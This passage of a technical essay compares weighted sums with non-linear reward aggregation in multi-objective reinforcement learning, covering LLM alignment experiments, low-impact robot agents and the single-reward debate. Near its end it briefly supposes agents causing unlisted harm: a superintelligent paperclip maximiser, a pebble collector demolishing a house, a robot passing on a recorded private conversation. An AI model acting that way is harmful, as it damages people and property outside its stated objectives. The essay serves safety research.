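2. Average its scores with those of all the earlier policies.
3. Find the point of the target set nearest to this running average.
4. Use the direction from the running average to that point as the next weights.

At the end, it returns an equal mixture of all the policies it has trained.

In the lock example without a drift penalty, suppose the rule is the minimum and c is 0.5, so the target set requires an average of at least 0.5 on each objective. Instructions and refusal tie under equal weights. If the algorithm picks instructions, the first policy scores (1, 0). The nearest point in the target set is (1, 0.5), which differs only in harmlessness, so all the weight goes on harmlessness and the second policy always refuses. The two policies average (0.5, 0.5), which is in the target set, so the algorithm returns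 an even mixture of them and never trains a policy that gives the general explanation.

Xiong and Singh prove that the gap between the trained policy's distance and the best policy's shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, apart from an error due to limited data about people's preferences.

For their experiments they used a version that needs less computation. They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B, an open language model, for each of three objectives (harmlessness, helpfulness and humour). A 2024 method by Shi and colleagues then combines the copies without further training. It multiplies their probabilities for an answer, each raised to the power of that objective's weight, and rescales. If each copy is the best policy for its own reward, the result is the best policy for the weighted sum. They ran seven rounds, using the average of the directions found so far as the weights. So in this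 version, each round's policy is one that a weighted sum ranks first.

The table shows the distance from the target set with p = 0.5, where lower is better. "Averaged parameters" is a linear method that averages the copies' parameters, and "combined probabilities" is Shi and colleagues' method with α as the weights.

| Importance weights | Objectives | Xiong and Singh | Averaged parameters | Combined probabilities |
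|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | Harmless, helpful | 0.229 | 0.971 | 0.808 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | Harmless, helpful | 0.015 | 0.078 | 0.103 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | Harmless, helpful | 0.184 | 1.153 | 1.137 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | Harmless, humorous | 0.335 | 0.362 | 0.337 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | Harmless, humorous | 0.720 | 0.882 | 0.723 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | Harmless, humorous | 0.217 | 0.391 | 0.396 |

The gains are large for the first pair of objectives and sometimes negligible for the second. Xiong and Singh's method also combines the copies' probabilities, so it differs from the method in the last column mainly in its weights. It outperforms that method because it chooses better weights. A trial-and-error search for good weights could have found the same policies.

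A fourth method in the experiment trained directly on the power mean of each answer's scores. It mostly did far worse, with distances between 0.56 and 2.41. The power mean requires positive scores, so this method replaced negative scores with zero. Xiong and Singh suspect that training then had no signal for improving those scores.

The results were mixed when the rule was the minimum. Xiong and Singh compared their method with max-min RLHF, an earlier method that maximises the lowest reward. For harmlessness and helpfulness, their method's lowest score was 0.034, against −0.135 for max-min RLHF. For harmlessness and humour, it was 1.097 against 1.146, so max-min RLHF did slightly better, although the paper describes the new method as better overall. In a further test, where the model had to satisfy two groups of users with different target sets, their method came closer than a variant of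 max-min RLHF in seven of ten settings.

Other non-linear rules reduce to weights in the same way. One is a threshold on average safety. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) shows that the best policy under such constraints is the best policy for the main reward plus a weighted sum of the safety scores. The weights are the constraints' Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the main reward would rise if each threshold were slightly looser. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the policy with the highest minimum score across objectives by searching for the right weights.

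In these methods, some set of weights could also have selected any trade-off that the non-linear rule selects. The rule is still useful because a designer may know that average safety must reach a certain level without knowing which weights achieve it, and those weights may have to change whenever the model or the reward models change.

### Better training or new trade-offs?

Many experiments report that some alternative beats fixed weights. If one model scores higher than another on every objective, its weighted sum is also higher for any positive weights. So if training on fixed weights produced the worse model, that training failed to maximise the weighted sum. A gain on every objective is therefore evidence of better training. To show that no weighted sum selects a particular trade-off, an experiment would need a model that no other model beats on every objective but that, for every choice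 of weights, has a lower weighted sum than some other model.

Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. Simple rules scored each quality as 0 or 1. They compared three sets of fixed weights with a method that changes the weights during training. This method raises an objective's weight when its training signal is still strong and also helps the other objectives. They ran the comparison with three reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives accuracy, average length in tokens (pieces of text) and clarity for each algorithm.

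| Algorithm and measure | Fixed, accuracy first | Fixed, equal | Fixed, brevity and clarity first | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: accuracy | 83.6% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| GRPO: length | 831 | 861 | 842 | 650 |
| GRPO: clarity | 94.8% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| REINFORCE: accuracy | 76.4% | 76.0% | 75.5% | 80.2% |
| REINFORCE: length | 1,375 | 1,336 | 1,361 | 1,202 |
| REINFORCE: clarity | 83.0% | 85.0% | 82.5% | 86.8% |
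| RLOO: accuracy | 81.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| RLOO: length | 1,100 | 847 | 824 | 701 |
| RLOO: clarity | 90.5% | 93.7% | 94.0% | 98.0% |

Under REINFORCE, changing the weights gave better results than every fixed setting on all three measures. The same was true under GRPO, except for one tie on accuracy. By the reasoning above, the fixed-weight models had not reached the best results for their own weights. Training with changing weights was also faster, by about six steps out of 70 on average. The weight on conciseness fell to about 0.2. Lu, Wang and colleagues explain that the model learns to be concise quickly, after which that weight is more useful on the other objectives.

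The second method keeps the user's weights and multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the model has just extended the front. The factor leaves the ratio of the weights unchanged, so it can't make a new trade-off rank first. Standard GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which cancels any factor common to the group. If the experiments used standard GRPO, the gains under it were probably due to chance.

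The method helped least where the objectives conflicted. With two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were less accurate, and Lu, Wang and colleagues report only limited gains. If fixed weights did poorly mainly because they miss compromises, one would expect the largest gains with these models.

### Interference between objectives

Lu and Jiang examined a common failure in which some objectives improve during training while another gets worse. They tested nine ways of combining objectives, including a weighted sum and a smooth form of Chebyshev aggregation, on several models and tasks. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than both random noise and 15% of its range while another improved.

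On a set of mathematics problems, 19 of 30 runs with REINFORCE met this definition, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models. Chebyshev aggregation also caused interference on the Qwen2.5 models, but on Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model of similar size, only the weighted sum did.

Joint training caused most of the loss in accuracy. A Qwen2.5 model got 53.5% of its answers right after training on accuracy alone, compared with 35.9% after training on an equally weighted sum of accuracy, brevity and clarity.

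Lu and Jiang explain how a fall can begin with a rule about covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. After a small training step, the change in an objective's average is approximately

step size × covariance between that objective's score and the combined score

For example, suppose a model gives two kinds of answer equally often. A long, correct solution scores 1 for accuracy, 0 for brevity and 0.5 for clarity. A short, wrong guess scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for each of the other two. With equal weights, the guess has the higher total, 0.67 against 0.5. The covariance between accuracy and the total is −0.04, so accuracy falls. If accuracy has more than 43% of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, the long solution has the higher total and accuracy rises.

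Their remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance drops below a target. In the mathematics test, it increased final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%. The weight on accuracy rose to 74% of the total, and the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. COVER appears to have moved the model along the front to a different trade-off, and it did so with a weighted sum.

The covariance rule predicts single training steps but is little help in predicting where training ends. In the mathematics runs, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the combined score was almost never negative. In a summarisation task, a model's summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and COVER did not prevent it.

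### Molecules that must pass every test

In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) report a larger advantage for a non-linear rule. They trained language models to modify drug molecules. A modification succeeds if it improves the deficient properties and keeps the others within set limits. The table shows success rates for a model based on Mistral 7B, trained with either of two learning algorithms. The non-linear rule was the geometric mean of the property scores with GRPO and a smooth version of their minimum with GDPO.

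| Training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Non-linear rule | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| Non-linear rule, rescaled scores | 48.9% | 47.0% |

The convexity argument doesn't apply here because the rule scores each molecule separately. A chemist who needs one molecule that is both safe and effective gains nothing from two molecules that are safe and effective only on average. Suppose one molecule scores 1, 1 and 0.1 on three properties, and another scores 0.65 on each. The arithmetic mean ranks the first higher, 0.70 to 0.65, while the geometric mean ranks the second higher, 0.65 to 0.46. The geometric mean better matches a test that a molecule fails if any property fails.

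But the experiment doesn't rule out that some weighted sum could have done as well. Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse than it was before training, which suggests that the reward was badly designed. The properties have very different scales, so those with the widest range dominate the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean's ranking, by contrast, doesn't change if one property's scores are multiplied by ten. For the last row of the table, Gao and colleagues corrected the difference in scales by converting each score to a number between 0 and 1 that rises steeply near the required level, but they didn't test the arithmetic mean with these converted scores. If each score were exactly 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a weighted sum with any positive weights would rank a molecule that passes everything first.

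### A front with one or two points

Yu and colleagues did look for trade-offs that a weighted sum would miss. They studied *agent harnesses*, the prompts, tools and control programs that turn a language model into an agent. Another language model repeatedly edited the harness, and the search kept versions that did well on functionality (the agent's code passes its tests) and security (the code resists a known attack). The search used Chebyshev aggregation with several weight settings.

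In the first two generations of one search, the front consisted of two harnesses. One scored 70.0% for functionality and 70.0% for security, and the other scored 56.7% and 76.7%. In the third generation, a harness scoring 70.0% and 76.7% matched or beat every other version on both objectives, so a weighted sum with any positive weights would select it. A search on a second benchmark ended with a front of two points. Weighted sums can select either point on a two-point front, because an unsupported option has to lie below a line between two others.

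Yu and colleagues also compared the aggregation rules on 30 programming tasks. The table gives the share of tasks for which the code was functional, the share for which it was secure, and the share for which it was both.

| Method | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Chebyshev aggregation alone | – | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| Full method with Chebyshev aggregation | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

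The full method adds a way of separating general improvements from those specific to one benchmark, and a planner that assembles a harness for each task. The paper is inconsistent about whether the weighted-sum search also had these additions. According to the main text, it did, which would make the comparison with the full method a fair test of the aggregation rule. The appendix treats the weighted-sum search as the counterpart of Chebyshev aggregation without the additions, which it beat by 6.7 percentage points, or two of 30 tasks. The appendix concludes that the Chebyshev rule by itself does not explain the full method's advantage. Whichever account is right, the full method did better than the weighted sum on both objectives, so the weighted-sum search had missed a harness that would have scored higher under its own rule.

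## A robot told to limit its side effects: what designers of aligned agents gain

Vamplew, Dazeley, Foale, Firmin and Mummery proposed non-linear aggregation to make agents safer. If it does, the reason may be that the agent can now select an action that no weighted sum selects, or that the designer found the new rule easier to state or tune. Experiments with *low-impact agents*, which try to do a task and to leave their surroundings as they found them, help to separate these explanations. Dario Amodei and colleagues suggested such agents in 2016 to protect against damage that the designer forgot to forbid, such as a robot knocking things over on its way.

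Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, built agents of this kind. They derive the impact reward from a *potential* φ(s), a number that is highest when situation s matches the original surroundings. A step from s to s′ earns

φ(s′) − φ(s)

Over a whole run, these rewards add up to φ(end) − φ(start), so damage the robot repairs cancels out and damage it leaves behind counts once. The robot doesn't have to remember its past impact, because its current situation determines the total so far.

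Vamplew, Foale and colleagues compared agents using several rules based on lexicographic ordering with an ordinary single-objective Q-learning agent. The agents learned from a task reward designed to leave out damage, while a separate performance score, which they never saw, included it.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, reused four of the test environments:

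| Environment | Quick way | Safe way | Penalty in the hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | Carry two bottles at once and risk dropping one | Carry one at a time | 50 per bottle left on the way |
| UnbreakableBottles | The same | The same, or pick up what falls | 50 per bottle left on the way |
| Sokoban | Push a box into a corner | Push it aside, which takes longer but is reversible | 25 per wall the box touches |
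| Doors | Leave the doors open (6 moves) | Close them again (8 moves) | 10 for leaving a door open |

They compared an equally weighted sum with a thresholded lexicographic rule that sets its threshold on impact. They also tried functions that transform each objective's score x before adding up the results:

| Function | Formula | Value at −3 | Value at −1 | Value at 1 | Value at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
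| Exponential | 1 − e^(−x) | −19.1 | −1.72 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Linear-exponential | x + 1 − e^(−x) | −22.1 | −2.72 | 1.63 | 41.0 |
| Split exponential-logarithmic (SFELLA) | ln(x + 1) above 0, otherwise 1 − e^(−x) | −19.1 | −1.72 | 0.69 | 3.71 |

A fourth function, SEBA, leaves the task score unchanged and replaces the impact score with −x². Smith and colleagues call the approach "soft maximin". Losses grow so quickly under these functions that the worst objective usually determines which action is chosen, but large gains on other objectives can still affect the choice.

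### Could a weighted sum have found the safe policy?

The obvious alternative is a weighted sum. In an earlier low-impact proposal, quoted in the discussion under *Learning Impact in RL*, the agent maximises u − μR, where u is its goal, R is a penalty for impact and μ is a positive weight.

One of Smith and colleagues' tests doubles as an indirect search for good weights, though that wasn't its purpose. They multiplied the task reward or the impact reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 to see how well each rule worked at different reward scales. For a weighted sum, multiplying the impact reward by 10 is the same as giving it ten times the weight, so their runs cover five ratios of weights. The table gives the hidden score, averaged over 5,000 training episodes and 100 repetitions.

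| Environment | Equal weights | Best weights tried | Threshold rule | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 6.05 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.76 | 28.77 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.86 | 10.76 | −10.29 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 5.75 | 3.87 | 4.38 |

The weighted sum looks dangerous in three of the four environments with equal weights, but with the best weights it scores higher than the threshold rule in all four. This comparison favors the weighted sum because the last two columns use only the original reward scale. SFELLA also improves at its best scale, to 10.92 in Sokoban and 8.29 in Doors. Still, the weighted sum can select the safe policy, and its low scores in the first column come from the choice of weights.

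In the Doors environment, each move lowers the task score by 1, and leaving a door open lowers the impact score by 1. Closing the doors gives (−8, 0), leaving them open gives (−6, −1), and a 10-move detour that avoids them gives (−10, 0). If a unit of impact is worth m moves, the agent closes the doors when −8 > −6 − m, which means m > 2. Equal weights (m = 1) are below this threshold and a ratio of 10 is above it, which is consistent with their respective scores of −0.47 and 5.75.

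The same reasoning applies whenever the ideal is to cause no damage at all:

1. Take the policy with the best task score among those that cause no damage.
2. Suppose that every other policy either causes no damage or causes at least d units of it on average, and that none improves the task score by more than t.
3. If each unit of damage costs more than t/d, no damaging policy can come out ahead.

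With a finite number of policies, every policy that does damage does at least some amount d above zero, so a large enough weight on damage makes a weighted sum reject them all. A test whose ideal is zero damage therefore can't show that non-linear aggregation selects anything a weighted sum can't.

According to Smith and colleagues, the hidden score is itself a weighted sum of the two objectives, in which one unit of impact counts as much as 10 to 50 units of the task. An agent that used those weights and learned perfectly would, by definition, get the highest possible score. The equal-weight agent did badly because its weight on impact was 10 to 50 times too small.

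In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew and colleagues report that on some side-effect problems, tuning a single-objective agent to find a safe policy was much harder and took much longer than tuning a multi-objective one. This is a real advantage, and it is plausible because small changes in weights can cause large changes in behaviour. But the advantage is in ease of tuning, and the result implies that a suitable setting existed for the single-objective agent.

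New behaviour does appear in another experiment by the same three researchers, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in which an agent has to keep up its supplies of food and drink. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink. Each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food, and each step on the tile between them removes 0.001 of both. An agent that spends a sixth of its time on the food tile and the rest on the drink tile gains about 0.0017 of each per step, before subtracting what it loses while crossing between them.

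The weighted-sum agent settled on one tile and let the other supply run down. Agents with the split function or a purely exponential one moved back and forth. No fixed weights favour moving back and forth, because even when the two tiles tie, crossing between them carries a small penalty that staying put avoids. The non-linear agents succeeded by taking their past totals into account, so a shortage of drink made drink more valuable.

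Side effects could also provide a real test of non-linear aggregation if the designer accepted some damage. A robot allowed to break one bottle in twenty might do best with a policy between the two extremes. That policy could be one that no weighted sum selects, like the courier's direct flight out and safe return.

### Rewards on the wrong scale

Designers rarely know the right scale for each reward, so an aggregation rule that still works when the scales are wrong is useful even if it selects no action that a weighted sum couldn't select. Rules differ in which scaling errors they can handle.

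The threshold rule is unaffected by the scale of the task reward, since it uses the task score only to rank policies that have an acceptable impact. Its score in Sokoban stayed between 10.76 and 10.88 when the task reward varied by a factor of 10,000. SFELLA was almost as steady in BreakableBottles, with scores from 5.51 to 6.54, while the weighted sum ranged from 1.35 to 6.01. SFELLA was steady there because of its logarithm. Since ln(100x) = ln(100) + ln(x), multiplying large positive scores by 100 adds almost the same amount to every option, so the differences between options barely change. SFELLA was much less steady in Sokoban, where its scores ranged from −11.05 to 10.86.

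Changes to the impact reward caused much more trouble:

| Environment and impact scale | Weighted sum | Threshold rule | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, × 0.1 | −14.99 | −14.95 | −14.98 |
| Sokoban, × 1 | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 |
| Sokoban, × 100 | 10.86 | 10.49 | 3.76 |
| UnbreakableBottles, × 1 | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| UnbreakableBottles, × 100 | 27.42 | 14.60 | 18.67 |

A threshold protects against side effects only if it is set on the same scale as the score it limits. When the impact reward was reduced to a tenth of its size, the threshold rule lost its whole advantage in Sokoban. The penalty for moving the box was then a tenth as large and apparently fell within the unchanged threshold.

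Exaggerating the impact makes the non-linear rules too cautious. Under SFELLA's formula, an impact of −1 counts as −1.72, and one of −10 counts as about −22,000. A small chance of dropping a bottle then outweighs anything the robot could achieve. In UnbreakableBottles, where the robot can pick the bottle up again, the same change hurt the weighted sum's performance much less than that of the non-linear rules.

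Taking the minimum of the scores is also sensitive to scale, but in the opposite direction to a weighted sum. Suppose a designer rates safety from 0 to 100 and speed from 0 to 1. Safety would dominate a sum with equal weights, but speed would determine almost every choice under the minimum, because any safety rating above 1 is higher than every possible speed rating. The robot would treat a plan rated 2 for safety the same as an equally fast plan rated 95.

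The result also depends on where the agent applies the function. In the experiments described so far, Smith and colleagues applied it to the agent's estimates of total future reward. When they applied it to each reward separately, SFELLA lost its advantage in BreakableBottles and did much worse than the threshold rule in Doors.

In Doors, for example, the agent gets 50 for reaching the goal, and after move penalties the task totals are 44 with the doors left open and 42 with them closed. If SFELLA is applied to these totals, closing the doors scores higher, at ln(43) = 3.76 against ln(45) − 1.72 = 2.09 for leaving them open. If it is applied at each step, closing the doors adds two moves at −1.72 each and only ln(2) = 0.69 for the repair, so leaving them open scores 2.74 higher.

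### Learning with fewer mistakes

After training, the best of the new functions performed about as well as the threshold rule. The gap between 6.54 and 1.81 in BreakableBottles therefore comes from mistakes made during learning. This matters for a robot that has to learn in a real building, where its mistakes can break things.

Smith and colleagues suspected that a smooth function helps because it keeps responding to small improvements, whereas a threshold rule ignores the task until the impact is acceptable and then ignores further reductions in impact. To test this, they rounded the agent's estimates before applying SFELLA. Rounding the impact estimates to the nearest 0.01 left the score in BreakableBottles at 6.61. Rounding to the nearest 1 reduced it to 4.08, and rounding to the nearest 100, which turns any ordinary impact into zero, reduced it to 1.39.

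The explanation fits these results, but it is not a reason to prefer non-linear rules in general. A weighted sum is also smooth, and it scored 6.05 with a hundred times more weight on impact.

Thresholds also make learning sensitive to noisy estimates, as they did for the courier. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues found this problem in the low-impact experiments, and Ding and colleagues describe its effect on stability and convergence as critical.

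In BreakableBottles, the limit on side effects can stop the robot altogether. A robot holding two bottles risks dropping one wherever it walks, and the risk is higher while it is still making random exploratory moves. Every way of finishing the task may then seem to break the limit, so the robot stays where it is. In some runs, progress on the task stalled at around episode 2,000 and caught up only at around episode 4,000, after the random moves had become rarer.

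More objectives make this kind of paralysis more likely. Suppose each action has an independent 5% chance of making each objective worse than doing nothing would. With 20 objectives, 64% of actions make at least one objective worse. With 100 objectives, more than 99% do. A rule that scores actions by their worst effect will then nearly always select doing nothing. One remedy is for the agent to ask a person for help when the non-linear rule rejects the action that a weighted sum would choose and leaves no usable alternative.

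### Goals that people can state

Objectives often come in units that are hard to compare, such as money, time and carbon emissions. Few people can say, for example, how many seconds of delay a broken bottle is worth. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives ease of use as a reason for preferring thresholds and an order of importance to other rules. It objects that Chebyshev aggregation is no easier for users to specify.

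In the Doors environment, a designer who moves the robot to another building can keep the rule "leave no door open" but may have to change the weight that produces this behaviour. If closing the doors took 30 extra moves instead of two, a weight of 10 would no longer be enough.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms for learning under a strict order of priorities. The agent maximises the first reward, then maximises the second among the policies that are best on the first, and so on. They prove that the algorithms converge to policies that are optimal in this sense, and use them to impose safety constraints. In a finite problem with zero damage as the first priority, a weighted sum with a large enough weight on damage would select an equally good policy, but the lexicographic method saves designers from having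 to find that weight.

Still, a strict priority can be a poor description of what people want, because it applies no matter how much time or effort it takes to obey. If closing the doors took the robot an hour, most building managers would probably accept an open door. Weights can express that trade-off, which a strict priority rules out. Thresholds are better when the designer knows an acceptable level, as with a legal limit on noise or radiation. Weights are better when the designer knows how much of one objective to give up for another. Smooth functions such as SFELLA are an option when neither is clear.

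SFELLA doesn't require designers to choose a threshold, but they still have to decide what counts as zero, because its formula treats zero as the border between gains and losses. A formula can also penalise the wrong action if it doesn't fit the rewards. SEBA assumes that impact scores are never positive, but in a potential-based scheme the robot earns +1 for closing a door. SEBA squares this score and changes the sign, giving −1, so it penalises the robot for repairing the damage.

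### When priorities change

Suppose the agent in Doors has learned with equal weights and stored a single number, −7, for leaving the doors open. The building's owner then decides that an open door is ten times as bad. The agent can't calculate the new total from −7, which could stand for six moves and an open door or for seven moves and no open door. An agent that stored −6 for the moves and −1 for the open door can calculate the new total of −16, compare it with −8 for closing the doors, and change its behaviour without further training.

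Vamplew and colleagues consider this flexibility especially important for aligned agents, because laws and social attitudes can change quickly. They acknowledge that a single-reward agent may be able to keep its model of how the world works when its reward changes, but it still needs experience of the new reward before it can adapt. They also acknowledge that multi-objective learning generally takes more computation, especially with many objectives, and that its algorithms are less developed.

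In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues base a procedure for human oversight on the same idea. The system first learns good policies for many possible priorities. Someone selects a policy, the system carries it out, and an overseer reviews the results and adjusts the priorities or adds an objective. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products. A system that tracks these objectives separately could detect that it has no information about which trade-off people want, and shut down or ask for instructions.

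As with the care robot, these benefits come from keeping the scores separate, not from a non-linear rule. The agent in Doors used a weighted sum both before and after the owner's decision.

### The dispute over a single reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that maximising a single reward can account for intelligence. They give the example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To maximise that reward, the robot would have to recognise dirty utensils, handle them, remember where they belong and perhaps encourage children to make less mess. The researchers expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, since the complexity comes from the environment.

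This hypothesis is about which abilities emerge. An agent could develop all of them and still choose a poor compromise between two objectives, so the existence of unsupported policies doesn't refute it. Their remark about weighted combinations of objectives conflicts with the 2018 argument, as does their claim that methods for special cases, including multi-objective learning, don't usually generalise.

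Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also point to animals, which have separate drives for food, water and company. But this evidence supports both sides, because they say evolution produced those drives by optimising only reproductive fitness. They accept that an artificial agent might develop internal rewards in a similar way, but think it more practical for designers to build in several objectives from the start.

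A reader of the forum post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* asked what the approach offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward covering everything is hard to specify, that the best trade-off may be difficult or impossible to learn from it, and that the agent can't adapt when values change. Only the second reason bears on whether a single reward can make some actions impossible to select, and "difficult or impossible" leaves that question open.

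In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat goals as preferences between probability distributions over histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest experience can express such preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard expected utility axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth, which concerns time, says that if the same event comes before two different histories, it may weaken the preference between them by a discount factor but may not reverse it.

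They discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Several rewards can express more goals than one can, they agree, but each additional goal violates at least one axiom. A limit on average harm illustrates how. Suppose a taxi company allows an average harm of at most 1 and otherwise wants as much income as possible:

| Plan | Income | Harm | Income when mixed equally with staying parked | Harm when mixed equally with staying parked |
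|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

When the two plans are compared directly, the careful one ranks first because the fast one breaks the limit. If a coin toss first decides whether the taxi stays parked, earning nothing and doing no harm, both plans meet the limit and the fast one ranks first. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws a different lesson from the same axioms. Because the axioms exclude goals whose values people can't compare or can't measure on a common scale, the paper recommends being open to other ways of describing an agent's goals. Both sides can accept the theorem and still disagree about whether a limit on an average, such as the courier's 88% rule, is a legitimate goal. Regulators often set such limits, so a designer may have to obey one whether or not it satisfies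 the axioms.

### An objective that nobody included

Silver and colleagues also imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. It might learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and found a company. They use this example to illustrate how much intelligence a simple reward could produce. Vamplew and colleagues think the example closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

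The pebble collector is dangerous mainly because its reward omits nearly everything people care about. Adding a second objective, such as low energy use, and combining the two with a minimum or a threshold would not protect a house on a pebble beach. Two plans with the same pebble and energy scores have the same value vector v, so they have the same f(v) for every function f. If demolishing the house yields one more pebble for the same energy, any rule that never lowers a plan's score for doing better on a listed objective will rank leaving the house standing no higher than demolishing it.

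An impact objective penalizes disturbances in general, so it covers many kinds of damage that nobody listed, but which kinds it covers depends on what the potential φ measures. A φ based on object positions registers a moved box or an open door, but not a private conversation that the robot recorded and passed on. Anyone who wants the robot to respect privacy has to include privacy in the objectives, whichever rule combines them.
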